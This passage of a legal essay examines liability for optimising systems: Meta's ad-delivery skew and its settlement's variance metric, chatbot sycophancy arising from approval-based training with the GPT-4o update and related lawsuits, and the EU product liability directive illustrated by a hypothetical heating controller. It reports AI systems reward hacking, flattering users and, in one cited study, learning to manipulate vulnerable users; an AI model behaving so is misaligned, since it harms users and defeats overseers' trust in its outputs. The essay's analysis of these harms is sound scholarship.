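These experiments would do little to help a claimant prove that Meta meant to exclude women, because its system could produce the same results without any employee deciding that women should not see timber jobs. Disparate impact is liability for a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the company had required a high-school diploma or certain test scores for jobs that did not call for them, and so turned away far more Black applicants than white ones. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act, the main federal law against housing discrimination, also allows such claims.

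A claim usually proceeds in three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disproportionate effect on a protected group.
2. The defendant can answer that the practice serves a legitimate interest.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that another practice would serve that interest with a less unequal effect.

In the timber example, the practice would be ranking ads by predicted clicks. The claimant does not have to explain what the software learned or show that anybody could have foreseen it, so the doctrine can apply to a shortcut that nobody chose. The last step resembles the search for a reasonable alternative design in product liability. An engineer would supply the evidence the claimant needs by building a delivery system that sells as many ads with less skew.

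The 2015 ruling also protects defendants, because a claimant must show that the defendant's policy caused a statistical gap, not only that the gap exists. That is usually difficult, but experiments that hold the advertiser's choices constant provide much of the evidence. A platform can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from responsibility for what other people publish. Ali and colleagues suggested that Facebook's active part in choosing each audience might make that defence harder to use.

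No court ruled on these points in Meta's case. The Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, and Facebook replied that the agency had "no evidence" about its delivery systems. Ali and colleagues published their experiments the following month. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued, alleging both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, and filed a settlement the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*.

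### What Meta agreed to do

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) sets fixed rules for ad targeting options, the part of the problem that was already well understood. Meta may not offer housing advertisers any targeting option that describes or relates to a protected group. It had to withdraw a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and it must give the department 30 days to object before adding a new option.

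Nobody could write a similar list for delivery, because the skew arises from predictions that change with every ad. The agreement therefore required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System to make the audience for a housing ad more closely resemble the people eligible to see it.

The parties signed the settlement before they had decided how well the system must work. Meta met with the department every month to discuss its tests and prepare to propose targets, and the agreement would have lapsed if the two sides had not agreed on the numbers. This let the department learn what was feasible before committing itself, but the targets probably reflect what Meta's prototype could achieve, since no court had said how much skew the Fair Housing Act tolerates.

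### Computing the variance of one ad

In the settlement, variance does not have its usual statistical meaning. It is the smallest share of an ad's impressions that would have to move between groups to match a baseline, an impression being one showing of the ad to one user. Imana and colleagues give the calculation:

variance = ½ × Σ | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |, summed over the groups

The delivery ratio is a group's share of the ad's impressions. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible users received in the past 30 days. People who use Facebook heavily therefore count for more in the eligible ratio.

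Take an invented letting agent who advertises a flat to every adult in a town. Equal numbers of men and women are eligible, but the women use Facebook more and received 60 per cent of last month's impressions. The ad has had 2,000 impressions, 900 to women and 1,100 to men, so the delivery ratios are 0.45 and 0.55. The variance for sex is

½ × ( |0.60 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.55| ) = 0.15

or 15 per cent. To match the baseline, 300 impressions would have to move from men to women. If the baseline had counted heads instead of impressions, the same ad would have had a variance of 5 per cent.

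For race, the system uses four groups:

| Estimated group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Hispanic | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| White | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The differences add up to 0.20, so the variance is 10 per cent. Users state their own sex, but Meta keeps no record of their race, so it estimates race from surnames and neighbourhoods and adds random noise to protect privacy.

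While the ad runs, Meta measures the variance repeatedly. A learned module then raises or lowers the ad's bid for particular users. The module receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race, and predicts which adjustment would bring the groups closer to the baseline. In effect, Meta has added a second optimiser, scored on the measured variance, to correct the first.

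### Targets and results

The targets are for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays at or below a threshold. The Justice Department (2023) listed them in a letter to the court, with three stages over that year. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results every four months. The table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which are the vast majority, alongside the results from two editions of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

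| Variance threshold | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, January–April 2024 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

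Meta met every target in both periods, though it met those for race only narrowly at first. Slightly lower targets apply to all ads with at least 300 impressions. For race, 80.1 per cent of these ads had to stay within the 10 per cent threshold, and 81.4 per cent did so in early 2024. Even in the better period, about one in seven of the larger ads had a variance for race above 10 per cent, which the settlement permits.

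Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from per-ad totals that Meta supplied. The match therefore confirms Meta's arithmetic but is little evidence that the underlying counts were right. Guidehouse had no records of individual users, so it tested Meta's sampling and its estimates of race on synthetic data. In June 2024, Guidehouse reported that Meta's count earlier that year had omitted some housing ads that advertisers had also labelled as credit or employment ads, and that some samples of eligible users had been too small. It estimated that Meta would still have passed without these faults.

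Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. The agreement barred any reviewer that either side had already used in the matter. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain why and describe a remedy. The department could invoke the dispute procedure only after two consecutive misses, and that procedure required at least 60 days of talks before a judge heard the case. A failing system could therefore have run for about ten months before a court considered it.

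### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Meta requires the label on real housing ads, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product instead. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget, aimed at lists of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. They made 36 comparisons, half for sex and half for race.

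Without the system, the variance for race was above 10 per cent in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. The variance for sex was smaller to begin with, at under 5 per cent in 15 of 18 comparisons without the system.

These results somewhat overstate how well the system works. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it as the average delivery of their own ads that ran under the system, and ads tend to be close to their own average. The experiment is good evidence that the system steers very different ads towards a similar audience, but weaker evidence that this audience matches the one the settlement requires.

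Meta had also extended the system to job and credit ads voluntarily, without binding targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, its audience was 43 to 44 per cent Black. With a job or credit label, the audience was 55 to 60 per cent Black, close to the 60 to 65 per cent with no label. This part of the study tested only one ad, on three audiences, but it suggests that the binding targets made a difference.

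### What a lower variance leaves out

On average, the system reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82 per cent and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02 per cent. Advertisers pay the extra cost without being told of it, and Guidehouse received no information about costs.

The formula permits this because it compares only shares. The letting agent's ad had 900 impressions among women and 1,100 among men, against a baseline of 60 to 40. Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing the ad to women 750 more times, or by cutting the men's impressions to 600. Researchers call the second route levelling down, since men would see the ad less and women would see it no more than before. In four of the six comparisons that Imana and colleagues examined for levelling down, both groups saw less of the ad once the system was on.

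Levelling down can be avoided. Imana and colleagues also split a $20 budget equally among four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the large majority of cases, the split reached more people in each group, at a lower cost, than a single campaign under Meta's system. They do not present this as a finished remedy, and it raises a legal problem. Housing advertisers may not target by race, so Meta would have to sort users into racial groups itself, which looks more like intentional discrimination than its present method does. A simpler fix would be to require that the system not reduce an ad's total impressions.

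The measure is also a proxy for the access to homes that the Fair Housing Act protects, and an optimiser could exploit the difference. Imana and colleagues describe an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. If the baseline is half men and half women, the variance is zero, because the measure counts impressions. The researchers recommend counting the people reached instead.

Coverage has a similar gap, because an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using nearly 33,000 political ads, assuming that spending on housing ads follows a similar pattern. The target for race lets 19 per cent of ads exceed the 10 per cent threshold. If those were the largest 19 per cent, they would account for 78.9 per cent of all impressions. Separate targets for small and large ads would close this gap.

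None of this shows that Meta has gamed the measure. The Justice Department stated that the system would operate on all housing ads, and Imana and colleagues present its selective use as a hypothetical. They did, however, measure the loss of reach. That loss could occur without any plan to evade the settlement, because the module learns only to reduce variance, not to preserve the size of the audience.

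The system misses some harms because it measures only sex and estimated race, while the Fair Housing Act also covers religion, disability, national origin and families with children. It also uses the audience the advertiser made eligible as its baseline. If a landlord uploads a list of customers who are nearly all white, the eligible audience is nearly all white too, and the variance can be close to zero. The ban on discriminatory targeting options only partly limits this, because an uploaded list of names does not include race.

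An incomplete measure can still be worth having. Before the settlement, the department had no agreed way to measure how skewed an ad's audience was. Changing the formula can fix three of the flaws that Imana and colleagues identified: the way it counts impressions, the way it weights ads and its omission of lost reach. They could identify these flaws because the formula and targets were public.

### The federal retreat and the end of the term

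In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows, give its enforcement low priority, and review existing court judgments that rest on it. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money.

According to the order, this kind of liability pushes firms to balance their results by race, and so to treat individuals according to race, to avoid being sued. Meta's system is a fair test of that argument because it adjusts bids to change the racial make-up of an audience. Its defenders can reply that the module never has access to any individual's race, and that the baseline is the audience the advertiser chose, not a government quota. Meta's software also created the skew that the module corrects.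 This reply is strong for the flat advertised to a whole town, but it would be less persuasive if Meta sorted users by race to split a budget.

An executive order cannot repeal the Fair Housing Act or overrule the Supreme Court's reading of it, so private claimants and state governments can still bring these cases. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in a District of Columbia court over how it delivers ads for colleges. The settlement did not cover those ads.

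The settlement's term was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from Guidehouse, which cover roughly the first half of the period in which the system had to run. The agreement requires no targets, reports or reviewer after its term. The department's promise not to sue over the same allegations expired with it, but the executive order makes the department unlikely to want a new case of this kind.

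Meta keeps changing the software that chooses audiences. AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs* reports that Meta now uses language models to describe an ad's attributes from its text and images, so that it can predict who will respond before anyone has seen the ad. Meta credits improvements to its ranking with 8.3 per cent more clicks on Facebook in one quarter. The variance formula would work just as well on the new software, because it requires data only on who was eligible to see the ad and who saw it. But once nobody has a duty to compute the variance, the public would probably learn of a new skew only if Meta disclosed it or outside researchers bought enough ads to find it.

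## Chatbots trained on user approval and the law of defective design

Meta's software measured clicks because it could not measure who would be a good tenant or job applicant. Chatbot developers similarly measure how many people liked an answer, which is easier than judging whether it was good for them. A chatbot trained on those ratings can raise its score by agreeing with users and flattering them, which researchers call sycophancy. Families and US states have sued chatbot makers over deaths and delusions that they blame partly on sycophancy, and courts now have to decide whether the way a chatbot responds can be a product defect.

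### How ratings come to reward agreement

Developers often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then fit a scoring program, called a reward model, to predict these choices. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the two answers' scores. Suppose 60 of every 100 raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one. The formula then gives the flattering answer a score about 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40). A chatbot that did nothing but maximise the score would flatter all 100 users, including the 40 who would have preferred candour. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting behaviour, which weakens this effect without reversing it.

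*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that both human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that matched the user's opinion to a correct one. This is reward hacking, since the rating rises while the answer gets worse. It is also hard to notice because the user it harms is often satisfied. For example, someone whose chatbot praises their bad idea will probably give the answer a good rating.

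### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

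OpenAI has not published the weights it gave these signals, but an invented example shows how a new weight can change which answer wins.

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total, approval weighted 0.5 | Total, approval weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.40 |

The flattering answer wins once the weight on approval exceeds 0.75. Neither signal has changed, and nobody has told the model to flatter anyone.

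In OpenAI's tests before the release, the model did well on prepared questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such user trials partly by thumbs-up counts, the same kind of data used in the new reward, so the trial was likely to favour a model that had learned to win approval. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company launched the update because of the trial users' reaction.

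OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In its longer account, the company promised to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. A claimant's lawyer could cite these sensible precautions as steps OpenAI might have taken sooner.

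### What experiments have measured

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 leading models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described deception or illegal conduct. If people endorsed 40 of 100 actions, the models would endorse about 60.

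The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. A single conversation with a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to repair it, yet they trusted the flattering model more and preferred it. This is good evidence of a modest harm to ordinary users, but much weaker evidence on whether flattery can drive someone to suicide, which no experiment could ethically test.

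Approval ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer, without rewarding them for approval. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they were more likely to confirm a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad. A developer that stopped using thumbs-up data could therefore still produce a sycophantic chatbot by training it to sound friendly.

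*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on ratings from simulated users, only some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when these users made up 2 per cent of the total, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the 2 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many real people are easy to manipulate, but a company that tested such a model on typical users would see little wrong.

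The figures that lawyers cite are weaker. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, of ChatGPT's conversations with Allan Brooks. Brooks had come to believe that he had made a mathematical discovery that broke modern cryptography. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent. The complaint also cites a Washington Post finding that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no" in 47,000 conversations. None of these figures has a baseline. A chatbot that answers sensible questions correctly will often say yes, and the newspaper studied conversations that users had chosen to share.

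### The lawsuits

| Case | Main legal grounds | Claim about approval or engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies, October 2024 | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death | The company built characters that imitate people to hold young users' attention |
| Raine v. OpenAI, August 2025 | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices, wrongful death | OpenAI built GPT-4o to create dependence, partly through sycophancy |
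| Florida v. OpenAI, June 2026 | Four consumer-protection counts, negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance | Sycophancy prolongs conversations, which sells subscriptions and supplies training data |
| Eight states v. OpenAI, October 2026 | Consumer protection, public nuisance | OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it |

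Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Her case was mainly about the app's imitation of a person, its sexual content and its lack of protection for children, and less about training on user approval.

Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT became the closest confidant of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines' claim is more directly about reward, because they object to a model that mirrored and affirmed whatever he felt. But Adam died in April 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so OpenAI's admissions about that update do not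 show how the version he used was trained.

Florida's lawyers conflate the two versions. They quote OpenAI's admission that the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous" in a passage about Adam Raine and four other users, though OpenAI was describing the April update. They also allege that OpenAI designed sycophancy as a feature to manipulate users into longer conversations. OpenAI describes the sycophancy as accidental, and the published evidence does not show that it was planned. Florida doesn't need to prove a plan for its design-defect count, which is based on strict liability. Even the civil penalty of up to $10,000 per wilful violation requires only that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

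On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They accuse the company of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and are seeking court orders, penalties and the profits it made from young users who came to harm, though the allegations remain unproven (Geo.tv, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

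Arizona comes closest to accusing OpenAI of reward hacking. Its attorney general, Kris Mayes, claims the company hid features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*). In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), she described "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails". Iowa focuses on missing warnings and restrictions, especially for minors, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026).

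Consumer law lets these states avoid some of the hardest questions. They only have to prove that OpenAI's safety claims misled people, not that ChatGPT is a product or that training it with a different reward would have saved anyone. But OpenAI could answer much of a deception claim by disclosing the sycophancy, without changing the chatbot.

### Two tests of a defective design

American states use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective, and some allow either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The European Union similarly defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Under the risk–utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, given how likely and how serious the harm is and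 what a safer design would cost. Many states also require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design.

Under the consumer expectations test, Florida argues that nobody using a chatbot for conversation expects it to volunteer suggestions about self-harm. This argument is strong, and a jury can assess it without engineering knowledge. The test works less well for flattery itself. People know that chatbots make mistakes, and ordinary consumers may come to expect more sycophancy as the press writes more about it. A defect could therefore become harder to challenge as it becomes better known.

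The Brooks conversations suggest a narrower version of the claim. Brooks asked ChatGPT several times whether his theory was real, and it assured him that it was. A consumer who expects occasional errors may still expect a warning when asking directly about safety or sanity. OpenAI could answer that users liked the product, but the test is how safe they expected it to be. Participants in the 2026 experiments also preferred the model that worsened their judgment.

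California's Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to cases where people know from everyday experience how safely the product should perform. Florida's Supreme Court was more generous to claimants in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), adopting the test without requiring proof of an alternative design.

In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The Raines could therefore force OpenAI to justify its reward signals without first proposing alternatives. OpenAI would presumably point to how much its users value ChatGPT. But the model learned to raise user approval, so a court that accepted ratings as proof of usefulness would repeat OpenAI's mistake of April 2025.

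### Is a different reward signal an alternative design?

Anyone harmed by the April update can easily point to an alternative design, because OpenAI went back to the previous version in about a day. Most claimants used other versions and need a different alternative. They also do not know whether those versions were trained on thumbs-up feedback. Only the training records would settle this, because OpenAI described such feedback in its first post as a general part of how it teaches its models, but said in its second that the April update added it.

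OpenAI could object that a reward signal is not part of the product, since customers receive the trained model and not the reward used to train it. The reward is like a factory mould in that respect, and courts judge the product rather than the mould. A claimant would therefore do better to define the alternative design as a chatbot that agrees less, and to offer the different reward as proof that OpenAI could have built it.

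There is some evidence that a chatbot can be made less sycophantic. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them, though it acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. These are the company's own figures for a later model, so OpenAI could argue that the technique was not available earlier. California lets juries in strict-liability cases hear about improvements a maker made after the injury (*Ault v. International Harvester*, 1974). Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called using thumbs-up data at all "risky", according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He was writing after the GPT-4o update, so his comment is better evidence of what a careful developer would do now than of what OpenAI should have known before.

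Florida's own proposals are vaguer. Florida argues that OpenAI could have left out the harmful features and done the safety testing its scientists recommended, and that it should have kept its safety research teams. Testing and research teams might have led to a safer design, but they are not designs themselves. A chatbot that agrees less would also have drawbacks. It could put off lonely users who have nobody else to talk to, and the experiment with warmer models suggests that a developer might have to give up some friendliness to gain accuracy.

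Claimants have evidence available to them that is rare with other products. An expert could give the same conversation to the model the user had and to one trained with a different reward, 1,000 times each, and count the dangerous replies. If the first model produced 240 and the second 30, the jury could compare the two designs directly. This comparison is weaker for a conversation that lasted months, because the second model would have sent different messages and the user would have replied differently from the start.

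### Products, speech and platforms

American courts have long refused to apply strict product liability to the ideas in a book. In *Winters v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms lost their case against the publisher. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product.

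In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, applied a similar distinction in Garcia's case. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, rather than from the ideas or expressions in it, and let most of the case proceed. Character.AI, Google and several families agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) cites another case, *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court allowed product-liability and negligence claims about an algorithm's design to go forward.

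A chatbot trained to please users does not fit neatly into Conway's distinction between defects in an app and defects in its expression. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. Sycophancy is also a design fault, but it appears only in what the chatbot writes, so it is a defect in both the app and its expression.

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, including court-awarded damages. Character.AI argued that its users have a right to receive the characters' words. Judge Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, but it did not decide whether the same is true of algorithms that respond only to how users behave. A reward built from thumbs-up counts looks a lot like such an algorithm. OpenAI publishes standards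 for how its models should behave, which would help it claim editorial judgment, but those standards explicitly discourage sycophancy, so OpenAI would have difficulty defending flattery as its own message.

A court order could raise a constitutional problem even if a damages claim does not. An order requiring OpenAI to make its chatbot contradict users more often would come close to regulating what the chatbot says.

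Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for other people's content, probably protects chatbot developers less than it protected Facebook. A chatbot composes its own sentences, and at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect such output. A developer that calls the output its own speech also makes it harder to attribute it to someone else. Courts disagree even about recommendations of other people's content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a platform's recommendations were its own speech and so fell outside Section 230, but in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another held that the law protected Facebook's ranking of posts.

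Causation may be the hardest defence to overcome. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the causal link to anyone else's carelessness, though many now make exceptions when the defendant could foresee it. The claimant must also separate the chatbot's influence from illness, family trouble and other possible causes. Logs can show what the chatbot wrote and when, but not what the user would have done without it.

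The defence changes when the victim never used the chatbot. The estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced her son's delusions until he killed her and himself. She had not accepted any terms of use and could not rate the answers. A reward based on the user's approval does not account for harm the user might do to others.

### The social-media trial

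The best evidence of how jurors see products built for engagement comes from a social media trial. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman known as K.G.M., who said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent, and $3 million in punitive damages.

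Judge Carolyn Kuhl had dismissed the product-liability claims in 2023 because she did not consider the platforms products. She allowed negligence claims about the companies' own design choices and held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred them. The claimant therefore focused on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay rather than on other people's posts.

This verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it helps claimants against chatbot makers on causation, because the jury accepted that a design could be a substantial cause of harm to someone who had other troubles. It also suggests that a case can survive even if the court decides the software is not a product. It helps less when the harmful behaviour was unintended. People at Meta and Google decided to build endless scrolling and automatic playback, but ChatGPT could become sycophantic without anyone at OpenAI deciding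 that it should. A claimant suing in negligence over sycophancy would have to show that the company should have expected it, and OpenAI's admission that it had discussed the risk before April 2025 would help.

### Naming the shortcut in a compliance demand

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, asking them to curb "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, as ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports. They cited at least six deaths that they linked to chatbots, including two teenage suicides. Their requests included safety tests for such outputs, independent audits and procedures for reporting incidents to users.

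A letter creates no new legal duty, but a company that received it can hardly claim later that it did not know of sycophancy. Such knowledge matters for negligence and for penalties that depend on what a firm should have known. The states that sued in October 2026 could also cite the letter as notice.

The demand is mostly for management-based oversight, since the companies would design their own tests. Unlike the Justice Department's settlement with Meta, it sets no numerical limit. Agreement alone would be a poor measure, because a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025), another study of sycophancy, avoided this problem by describing the same moral conflict from each side in turn. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. Both answers cannot be right, so a regulator could count such contradictions without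 deciding which party was right. A chatbot could pass that test and still respond badly to a user in distress, whose conversation may run for months and has no opposing side to compare.

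## Liability that does not depend on foresight: the European directive and the American proposals

Families who sue chatbot makers in the United States must persuade a court that a chatbot is a product and, in many states, that a safer design was available. A new European directive treats all software as a product and does not require claimants to show that a safer design was available. It also holds the maker liable without fault, so what the maker should have foreseen matters much less, although it is still relevant to one of the defences. American lawmakers have been more cautious. California has abolished one defence, and two senators want to make companies liable for hacking by their AI agents.

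### A controller that saves on frost protection

A hypothetical company sells a learning controller for home heating and rewards it for low energy bills. Frost protection runs the boiler whenever the pipes come close to freezing, which raises the bill. The company trains the controller on simulated mild winters in which no pipe freezes, so the controller learns to switch frost protection off. The company sells 100,000 controllers. In the first winter, pipes burst in 100 homes (0.1 per cent), at a loss of €12,000 per home, or €1.2 million in total. Testing the controller against simulated hard winters would have cost €300,000 and halved the loss.

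To prove negligence, the households must show that a reasonable company would have run the test. American lawyers often measure reasonable care by Learned Hand's rule in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under that rule, a firm should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Testing would have prevented €600,000 of harm, so the company should have tested. But suppose its engineers believed that only 0.01 per cent of homes would have trouble.

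| | At the believed rate, 0.01% | At the true rate, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with burst pipes | 10 | 100 |
| Expected loss | €120,000 | €1,200,000 |
| Loss that testing would prevent | €60,000 | €600,000 |
| Cost of testing | €300,000 | €300,000 |

By the company's estimate, it would have spent €300,000 to prevent €60,000 in expected losses. If a court finds that estimate reasonable, the company was not negligent, and the households or their insurers bear the whole €1.2 million. The households would reply that no reasonable engineer would trust such an estimate for a system rewarded only for low bills, because OpenAI's boat-racing experiment had shown years earlier that an optimiser can disregard whatever its score leaves out.

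### What the directive counts as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853, adopted in 2024) replaces a directive of 1985. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same day as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A household that bought its controller in November 2026 has to rely on the older rules.

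Software is a product under Article 4. Recital 13 adds that this holds whether the software sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and that an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which guide courts but do not bind them.) Information is not a product, so courts will still have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful reply counts as information or as part of the software. The controller is clearly covered, even if the learning happens on the company's servers, because the directive treats a digital service as part of a product that needs it to perform one of its functions. One example in the recitals is a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge.

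When courts judge whether a product has the safety that a person is entitled to expect, they must consider any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. No other passage in these laws and bills comes so close to describing reward hacking. Under recital 31, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by warning users of every conceivable side effect.

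Strict liability means the claimant need not argue about the company's diligence, but the court must still decide what the public is "entitled" to expect. The invented case is easy because nobody buys a heating controller expecting frozen pipes. It would be harder if the controller let bedrooms cool to 12 degrees at night and an elderly owner fell ill, because the company could argue that people who buy a device to cut their bills accept cooler rooms.

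Makers of older kinds of product could often argue that the product was sound when they sold it and became defective later. The directive keeps that defence except where the defect comes from software within the maker's control, which lasts for as long as the maker can send updates. Recital 50 expressly includes machine-learning algorithms.

A change to a product counts as a substantial modification if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. (National or EU safety rules may set a different threshold for particular products.) Under recital 40, an AI system can modify itself in this way through continuous learning. The law then treats it as newly marketed from that moment, so the ten-year limit on claims starts again. A company that says it did not foresee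 the controller abandoning frost protection is therefore helping the household to prove a substantial modification. A controller sold in November 2026 might even come under the new directive if it learned to do this the following January, though that reading is arguable and no court has yet considered it.

### How a household would prove its case

Under strict liability, a claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The household can show that its kitchen flooded, but it does not know what the company rewarded the controller for, and a power cut could also have frozen the pipes.

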